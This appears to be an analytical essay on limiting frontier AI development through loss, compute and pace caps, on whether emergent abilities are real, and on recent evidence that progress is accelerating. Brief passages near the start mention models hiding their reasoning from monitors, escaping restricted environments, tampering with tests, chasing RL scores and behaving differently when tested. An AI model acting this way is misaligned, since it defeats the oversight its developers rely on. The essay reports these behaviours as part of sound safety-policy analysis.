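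A developer could also obey the pretraining limit and put its remaining compute into RL. Kaplan fears that this would make models less safe, because flawed RL tasks can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. If larger pretraining runs produce better-behaved models, a cap on pretraining could be counterproductive. But four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan warns that the larger models are more aware of being tested, which complicates the comparison.

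Kaplan also concedes part of Pachocki's point about monitoring, agreeing that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. But he thinks developers can still detect specific misconduct, such as escaping a restricted environment or tampering with a test, if they strengthen the monitoring models in proportion.

Instead of a single loss threshold, he proposes a combination of measures, including capability indices applied after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. The two companies differ less than it first appears, since Pachocki's limits would rest on "perplexity and other measurements". A joint rule could stop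 a developer at a given loss or a given capability score, whichever came first. It would sometimes stop a relatively weak model such as GPT-4.5 early, and developers would have to accept this in advance.

### Limits on compute

A limit on compute is simpler to state, and inspectors could in principle check it against chips and electricity use. Its weakness is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many used far less. The absolute limit that Hillebrandt proposed in 2023 would have allowed most of them.

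MAI-Base-2 is another example. Microsoft trained it in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports the company's claim that its pretraining was 4 to 12 times more efficient than that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese competitor's model. The range is wide, and nobody independent appears to have confirmed it. If the claim is even roughly right, two developers under the same compute limit could finish with very different models.

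A different approach limits the total compute a company uses to improve its models, rather than the compute it uses in one run. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of compute should count towards that total. Their definition has to slow progress substantially, be simple enough for experts to agree on, and keep working when companies relabel their activities to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all these conditions, but it would discourage safety research and access for outsiders. They therefore exclude some work, but would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up progress. If the exclusions proved too hard to judge, they would drop the ones for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

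Such a limit would cover RL as well as pretraining, which is its main advantage over a limit on loss. But it might slow progress only modestly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute, so companies that gave up a large share of theirs would fall behind less than one might expect. With the exponent of 0.15 used above, halving the compute raises the removable part of the loss by only about 11%.

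ChinaTalk counts this in favour of the policy because one country could more easily act alone. The article puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates a gap of 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American progress. It concludes that limits on inputs would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, limits may not provide much extra time for safety work.

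### Limits on pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers must slow the improvement of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their own successors without human involvement. But Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

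The speed limit would be a waiting period. For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and an authorised regulator could extend the wait, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models. Amodei thinks even two weeks would prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends.

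A waiting period is attractive because it guarantees time to study the current model without anyone having to predict what the next one will be able to do. How much it slows development depends on the length of the cycle. If a new model took 120 days to build its successor, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 60-day wait by at most 50%. The real delay would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. If cycles shrank to a month, a 60-day wait would triple their length, so the rule would have the most effect when progress was fastest.

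Verification is weaker. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's waiting period or its decision to postpone its next pretraining run. The 14-day rule exempts safety, security and alignment work, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies, so it could relabel other work as exempt. Westover and Sheffield try to solve this problem. Embedded evaluators would help only if they could see how staff were using the new model.

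ChinaTalk does not count longer waits before public release as pacing, because a company can keep building stronger models during the wait. Such waits may protect the public from misuse, but they do nothing about a model that is already dangerous inside the company.

### Whether anyone can measure the frontier

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to that of a pause. OpenAI's models give his objection some support, since GPT-4.5 is ahead of o3 when compared by loss but well behind it when compared by AECI. Even the waiting period needs a measure of capability, because a regulator has to decide which new models are significantly more capable than the old ones.

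The objection is strongest against a precise speed limit, such as a fixed yearly gain on one scale. Developers could technically meet such a limit while improving abilities the scale left out. Coarse limits need less accurate measurement. If the stopping points are far enough apart, a moderate error makes a developer stop somewhat early or late but does not let it pass several of them unnoticed. A waiting period could apply by default to every new frontier model except those that a developer could show were no stronger than the last.

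Publishing the measurements would be useful even without an agreed limit. Mowshowitz says that scores need not be comparable between companies at first, because how they change within one family of models matters most. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have published at least some of their figures. A record that also gave each model's amount of RL and capability test results would show how much capability a given loss allows. Developers need to know this before they can choose a limit with any confidence.

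## Whether sudden gains are real or produced by the scoring

The case for each of the three views depends partly on how suddenly abilities appear. If they always grow smoothly, forecasts from small models can work, and a modest margin between tests is enough. If some appear without warning, forecasts will miss them, and the case for agreeing on limits in advance is stronger. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how many of the sudden gains in published results were real changes in the models and how many were produced by the scoring.

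### The claim that abilities emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of test scores against training compute, the scores for such an ability stay flat at the level of guessing and then rise steeply. A developer who extrapolated from the flat part would wrongly predict that larger models will fail too.

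Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar sums. The 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, was the first to score higher. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models (2025)*, a survey of the debate, refers readers to a list of 137 reported cases of such gains.

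Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead people, as they did on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later scored above chance without the changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues note that better data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale. They also anticipated the main objection, that a test with no credit for partly correct answers can hide steady progress. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still at chance. But they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise, and sharp rises also occurred on classification tasks, which do not require the model to get a long answer entirely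 right.

### How scoring can create a jump

The best-known reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that models can get steadily better at predicting each token while their test scores stay near zero and then shoot up. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and all L tokens of an answer must be right, then

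chance of a right answer = p^L

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which is only approximately true. For an answer of 30 tokens, it gives these results:

| Tokens right | Average number wrong out of 30 | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 0.002% |
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

Going from 70% to 90% removes two thirds of the errors but raises the test score by only four points, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by 70 points. Small tests exaggerate the contrast because a success rate as low as 0.1% usually shows up as zero.

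Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, the models seemed to acquire the longer sums suddenly. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement was steady. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on the original measure.

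"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there. One was exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model assigned the right option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. BIG-Bench also has so many combinations of task, score and model family that a few could show jumps by chance.

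Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. A family of models improved steadily at classifying images of handwritten characters, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they earned a point only for several correct answers in a row. Together, these experiments show that scoring can produce a jump, and that it did so in some of the best-known cases.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

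In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his co-authors are more careful in the paper, writing that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported cases appear to be illusions. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

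Danger can also jump while the underlying measure improves smoothly, if harm depends on the whole task succeeding. Suppose breaking into a network takes 30 steps, and a single mistake ends the attempt. An attacker using a model that gets 90% of steps right succeeds 4% of the time, compared with 74% for a model that gets 99% right. Exact match is the appropriate score here, and its sudden rise reflects a real increase in danger, even if nothing sudden happened inside the model.

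A developer could track the success rate per step and use it to calculate the chance of completing the whole task, but the calculation magnifies errors. If the developer forecasts 97% per step, give or take one percentage point, the chance of completing all 30 steps could be anywhere from 29% to 55%. That chance also depends on whether the model can recover from mistakes. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right at the first attempt and then learns to notice and repair half of its errors. Its chance of completing the task rises from 21% to 47%, although the first-attempt accuracy that the developer was tracking hasn't changed.

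The developer must also know what to track. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth measures after others had found the jumps, and for tasks with known answers. A developer cannot measure progress on a task that nobody has thought of. Pachocki is concerned about abilities that nobody has thought to test, so the scoring argument does not resolve his concern.

Even when the correct answers are known, the smooth measure may predict the score poorly. Schaeffer and other colleagues showed this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed individual questions through each step of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a test score.

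On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the correct answer only with the other options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. The probabilities of the wrong options shift unpredictably with scale, and averaging over many questions does not cancel out these shifts.

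Replacing right-or-wrong marking with the Brier score did not restore the link between scores and compute, even though the same change had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 experiments. A measure that makes a past curve look smooth is therefore easier to find than one that predicts the next point.

### Abilities that start below a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens.

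On eight of their twelve tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, and the maths problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. On these, the three main models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. All 28 smaller models finished near chance on the same four tests, so a developer who had only those models would have had no trend to extend. (The value of 2.2 is not comparable with OpenAI's published losses.)

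To see whether scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval. Both improved markedly once the loss fell below the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, had already been improving before that point, but it can improve without the model getting any better at identifying correct answers. On a four-option question, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that assigns 25% to every option scores 0.75.

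The multiple-choice format does not seem to explain the late gains either, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four tests that improved late were harder. However, their check with continuous measures covered the exam questions but not the maths problems, which were marked correct only if the final answer was right, so scoring may still explain part of the pattern there.

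These curves show a late start more than a sudden jump. Once the loss was low enough, scores rose gradually over many checkpoints. Forecasts based on earlier scores can miss a late rise, unless the developer uses something like Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method to make it appear earlier. But a developer who tests often would see the scores begin to rise and could have time to respond.

### Abrupt change within a single run

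The most direct evidence for real jumps comes from following individual training runs closely. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 runs of Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten runs at each size differed in their random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters.

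In one task, the prompt contains a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the correct token. This measure is continuous, and the answer is only one token long, so the p^L formula cannot produce a jump. The probability stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run.

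A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% would be invisible on an ordinary graph, so there may have been earlier progress. But the researchers also found a specific change inside the model. Pythia models are transformers, the usual design for language models, and their attention heads determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Before the jump, two of the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

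Baherwani and colleagues tested whether this change caused the new ability by copying attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, without changing the earlier model's parameters. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance. The researchers found similar jumps on three other tasks: repeating a phrase from earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence with two names.

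The phrase-repetition task relies on induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "tion" followed "atten" earlier in the prompt, the head makes "tion" more likely after the next "atten". According to Baherwani and colleagues, Olsson's group found that these heads form within a short window of training and sharply improve in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without further training.

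Researchers can more easily study why the change is so abrupt in artificial tasks where they know the correct attention pattern. In one, the model had to work out each of 16 output bits from 3 of 16 input bits. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time it found the right inputs for another output bit. In a second task, each output depended on a few neighbouring cells of a longer input. With 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct cells, learning began after about 100 steps. The models had been missing one component and learned the rest easily once they had it. Zero progress on a test is therefore poor evidence that a model is far from learning the ability.

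### Delayed generalisation

Grokking is another form of delay, in which a model memorises its training examples, bringing its training loss down, but begins to answer new examples correctly only much later. Power and colleagues named the effect in 2022 after seeing models trained on small sets of calculations go from chance to perfect scores on new examples. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from the abrupt learning in their own experiments, where the training loss itself drops suddenly. A developer cannot detect grokking from training loss and needs to test the model on questions it was not trained on.

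Classic grokking is less likely in pretraining because a large body of text leaves the model much more to learn. But Du and colleagues suggest that a model may already have learned some patterns in the data, such as addition, while it is still far from fitting the rest. Something similar to grokking could then happen with individual skills.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models (2026)* provides some evidence from grammar. It measures

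margin = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

For most grammatical patterns, this margin widened during the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose. Different patterns improved at different checkpoints, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the overall loss when a model acquires a particular skill, though some of the gains may have been gradual.

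Michaud and colleagues suggest that sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss curve because a model learns many separate skills, each suddenly, and the average over all of them improves steadily. The Pythia results support this idea, since the jump came at different times even for different examples of the same task. A benchmark that averaged many examples would therefore look smoother than any one of them.

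*Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps. It cites sharp changes in continuous measures, losses on individual examples and internal representations. It does not settle which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

### How much depends on the random seed

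Two models of the same size, trained in the same way, can differ completely on a task because they started with different parameters. Zhao and colleagues found that scores on many tasks fall into two groups, with some random seeds producing a model that solves the task reliably and others producing one that fails. The share of successful seeds rises as models get larger. Lourie and colleagues cite these results as evidence that some gains remain "stubbornly emergent" even though changing the metric can remove others.

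The Pythia runs show the same pattern. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The task with two names was harder, and most seeds still could not do it at around 124 million parameters.

Averaging scores across runs with different random seeds can hide the fact that some runs learn a task and others don't. If three runs out of ten solve the task and seven fail, the average score may be 30%, even though no model scores close to 30%. A developer who trains only one model of each size can mistake a gradual rise in the chance of success for a sudden jump caused by scale. If 20% of runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next, there is a 64% chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds.

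Luck may therefore account for some of the jumps in published comparisons, most of which use a single model at each size. If a single small run lacks an ability, that is weak evidence about whether the next run will have it, even one of the same size. A forecast for such a task should give the probability that the model will have the ability rather than an expected score, which could be one that no actual model gets.

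### From small models to frontier runs

The small-model experiments show that an ability can appear abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly, so a developer of a large model cannot rule out a sudden new ability just because the loss curve has no visible break. The experiments also give researchers a way to test suspected jumps, by measuring the probability of the correct answer on individual examples and then looking for a matching change inside the model.

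These results do not show that dangerous abilities will appear in the same way. Baherwani and colleagues stress that their Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks were simple. The largest K2 model has about 900 times as many parameters as the largest of those Pythia models. Breaking into a company's network involves many skills, and it isn't clear whether combining them makes progress smoother or more abrupt.

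If strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, progress should be smoother, as it is for an average over many questions. If every skill is essential, a model can go from failing to succeeding when it gains the last one. Suppose a task needs five separate skills, and a model has an 80% chance of having each. It has all five about 33% of the time. If each chance rises to 95%, it has all five about 77% of the time. Experiments on single-token answers cannot show which description fits a real cyberattack.

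The effect of the random seed is also uncertain in frontier models. Larger models succeed more reliably at a fixed task, so a frontier model will almost certainly learn to copy a string whatever its seed. But the abilities that matter for safety are usually ones that the newest models can only just manage, and the seed may still affect those. Frontier runs cost far too much for developers to test this by training ten copies with different seeds.

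The speed of the change may also differ between models. Pythia's later checkpoints were about 0.7% of the run apart. A change that took the same share of K2's pretraining would last about 105 billion tokens, less than the roughly 160 billion between the checkpoints that the K2 Team usually kept for evaluation, so the ability could be absent at one checkpoint and complete at the next. If the change takes a fixed number of tokens instead, it would fill even less of the gap between checkpoints. In either case, a developer who tested more often would learn sooner that the model had the ability, but might not see an earlier stage at which it was only partly capable.

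All these training experiments concern next-token prediction, so they provide no evidence about whether RL produces similar jumps, although developers now get much of their progress from post-training. The K2 Team released 380 intermediate versions of its models, which would let researchers look for abrupt changes in much larger models and in some later stages of training. But with only one run of each model, researchers could not tell how much of what they found was due to the random seed.

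## Whether frontier models have jumped ahead of trend

The experiments on small models show what can happen during training, but outsiders studying frontier models mostly have to rely on a list of finished models with their release dates and test scores. A surprisingly high score on that list can have any of three explanations. The model may have gained an ability abruptly partway through its training (a jump within one run). It may be much better than its predecessor, with progress then returning to the old rate (a step between successive models). Or progress may have become faster, so that later models also score above the old trend line (a steeper trend).

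These patterns call for different precautions. A developer can notice jumps within a run by spacing checkpoints closely, but it needs a wide margin for steps whenever it starts a new model. If the trend becomes steeper, all of the developer's old test intervals are too long. In the earlier example with a 40-hour limit and quarterly tests, the alarm level would fall from 24 hours to 14 if time horizons doubled every two months instead of every four.

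### What release dates can hide

The leading companies rarely publish scores for checkpoints, so there is almost no public evidence about jumps within frontier training runs. Published scores can show that one model is much better than the last, but release dates may mislead readers about how long the improvement took.

Suppose a developer's models improve by a steady 1.25 points a month. The developer finishes one model in January but holds it back until April, then finishes another in June and releases it at once. The second model is 6.25 points better after five months of work. Anyone who goes by release dates will think the developer gained those points in two months, at two and a half times the true rate.

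A steeper trend is easier to establish from public data, because it involves many models and errors in individual dates partly cancel out. But it takes time to confirm, and unreleased models can change the conclusion.

### The steeper trend since 2024

The best public evidence of a change in pace is the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses data up to December 2025 and finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, some 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year. At that rate, the best score would have risen by about 13 points between April 2024 and the end of 2025, but it rose by about 25.

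The change also appears in other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several curves with a single straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. The best fit overall used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast.

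This case therefore combines a step with a steeper trend. A single bent line doesn't separate the two, so April 2024 is only an approximate date for the change. The first reasoning models came out later that year. The acceleration is fairly certain, but its size is less certain. Several other curves fit almost as well on individual metrics, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

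Growth in the index has not clearly sped up again since then. In an Epoch AI update with data to 1 September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Any further acceleration in 2026 would have to be too recent to show in that average, or limited to some developers or to unreleased models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but did not release it to the public. Its system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, compares growth on AECI before and after a chosen breakpoint. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses the results. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28) with the break at Opus 4.6.

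The "eight months" in the article's title comes from the higher ratio, since 4.28 times two months is about 8.6 months. Its author also read the scores off Anthropic's graph as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, an 8-point gain that would have taken about six months at the old rate. In the system card for its next model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rose 13.6 points a year. By that measure, Mythos Preview arrived about five months early, or made about seven months of progress in two.

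All these figures depend heavily on one model. When the break is at Opus 4.6, only Mythos Preview determines the later slope, so a small change in its date would change the result a lot. A gain of eight points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, but the same gain over four months is a rate of only 24. Timing alone could explain the whole gain only if the real interval between the two models was about six months.

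The sceptical reading comes from comparing Mythos Preview with models from all companies. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch's index, though Epoch had not yet published an official score for it. A commenter on his post points out that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own figures. The two readings are therefore compatible. Mythos Preview was well ahead of what Anthropic's earlier models suggested, and roughly where the trend predicted the best model from any company would be. Anthropic had been behind on this index, so it may just have caught up.

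Todd also considers an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that training it took about 10²⁷ FLOP, although Forecasting AI Futures notes that this would be close to the industry's long-term trend. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research and said the models available at the time had not helped significantly. It based this on interviews with the people involved, but would not publish details of the advance.

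Estimates of Mythos Preview's time horizon varied widely. Todd estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 40 hours, while Forecasting AI Futures put the figure at 87 hours. METR's measurements could not show which estimate was closer, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. This made a one-off jump look more likely than a steeper trend, and Forecasting AI Futures judged that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score gave little information about how fast Anthropic's best models were improving. Estimating that rate required later models, and Anthropic did not release the most informative ones for several months.

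### Research mathematics at a loss of 0.76

For more than a year, OpenAI had been testing its models partly on open math problems. According to Jakub Pachocki's post for OpenAI, the groundbreaking results began once the company switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He recalls that solutions to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

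There was no numerical trend from which to predict this. Earlier models had not produced such results over a long period, and the new model did so in a short one. That is good evidence of a large practical change between successive models, and the people who saw it were qualified to judge the answers. But Pachocki does not give the number of problems, the number of attempts at each, or the previous model's loss, so nobody else can work out how much better the new model was.

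Steady progress can also look sudden when models are tested on open problems. Mathematicians have solved most of the problems within their reach, so the ones that remain are concentrated just beyond it. Suppose they can solve problems up to a difficulty of 100. A model that improves from 80 to 95 still solves no open problems, while one that improves from 95 to 105 may solve many at once, even though its gain is smaller. To distinguish steady progress from an abrupt change in ability, OpenAI could test both models on problems of varying difficulty, including some solved ones kept out of training. It could also test checkpoints of the new model, since only these would show whether the ability appeared suddenly during the training run.

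The loss of 0.76 is therefore that of the first model with which OpenAI saw these results, not a measured threshold. The ability may have started at a slightly higher loss in a checkpoint that nobody tested, or it may have depended on post-training that the earlier model had not received.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, the public got a partial view of Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company's models are improving and how much of the speedup is due to AI. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for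 analysing the data.

The team saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and historical data on algorithmic efficiency. It also saw headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, the METR team thinks progress is probably about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

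| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 times |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lower of the two ratios in the Mythos Preview card has held up much better than the one behind the "eight months". The range of results from other choices of analysis is also wider than the confidence interval and extends almost to no acceleration. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why METR got a lower figure when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'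 models.

### What the unreleased models add

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. These dates mark the end of training, so release delays do not affect them.

Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the public models alone could be explained by a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The unreleased models don't fit that explanation because they lie on a steeper line. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they also account for the difference between METR's estimate and the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card.

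This is the strongest evidence of a steeper trend in 2026, but it covers one company and a few models trained within months of each other. The models may share an improvement that Anthropic cannot repeat. If so, the points would reflect one large jump spread over several models rather than a steeper trend, and telling the two apart would require results from later models.

### Compute, AI assistance and the choice of tasks

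METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration, although growing compute could still account for much of the total progress. METR's view counts against the idea that unusually large training runs sped up Anthropic's progress as a whole, but a large run could still have helped Mythos Preview.

METR guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It thinks other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's claim that people made the advances behind Mythos Preview. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and that fully autonomous work still contributes less.

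In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they were without AI help. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and researchers disagree about what such a figure would imply. In April, staff had reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Greenblatt thought a true fourfold gain would already speed up progress by about 1.75 times. These estimates differ widely because experiments need computing power as well as researchers' time, and nobody knows exactly how much each contributes.

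The index also covers only some kinds of work. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may have sped up less. Developers can train models directly on tasks with clear answers, so the index's narrow coverage is a serious limitation for any safety case that depends on judgement or long-term planning. METR also gives reasons it may have underestimated the change, including signs that some growth rates have risen further and that AECI has sometimes understated real-world effects.

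### Redactions and the twofold threshold

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details could help other companies develop AI faster too.

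The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

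In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. When estimates are this uncertain, a developer that waits for clear proof of a factor of two will probably respond late.

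McCandlish promised on 5 November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its policy. The most useful addition would be a table of scores and training dates for the unreleased models, with separate results for messy tasks, so that outsiders could try different breakpoints. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests of public models also point to rapid gains in abilities relevant to AI research, along with growing difficulty in measuring them.

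### What a compute budget now predicts

If METR is right about compute, a developer that estimates capability from its compute budget will underestimate the next model unless it also updates its figure for better methods. On a logarithmic scale, growth in effective compute is the sum of growth from compute, c, and growth from algorithms, s. When the total doubles and c stays the same, growth from algorithms becomes

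2(c + s) − c = c + 2s

Algorithmic progress has therefore sped up by a factor of 2 + c/s, where c and s are the earlier contributions of compute and algorithms. The factor is 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

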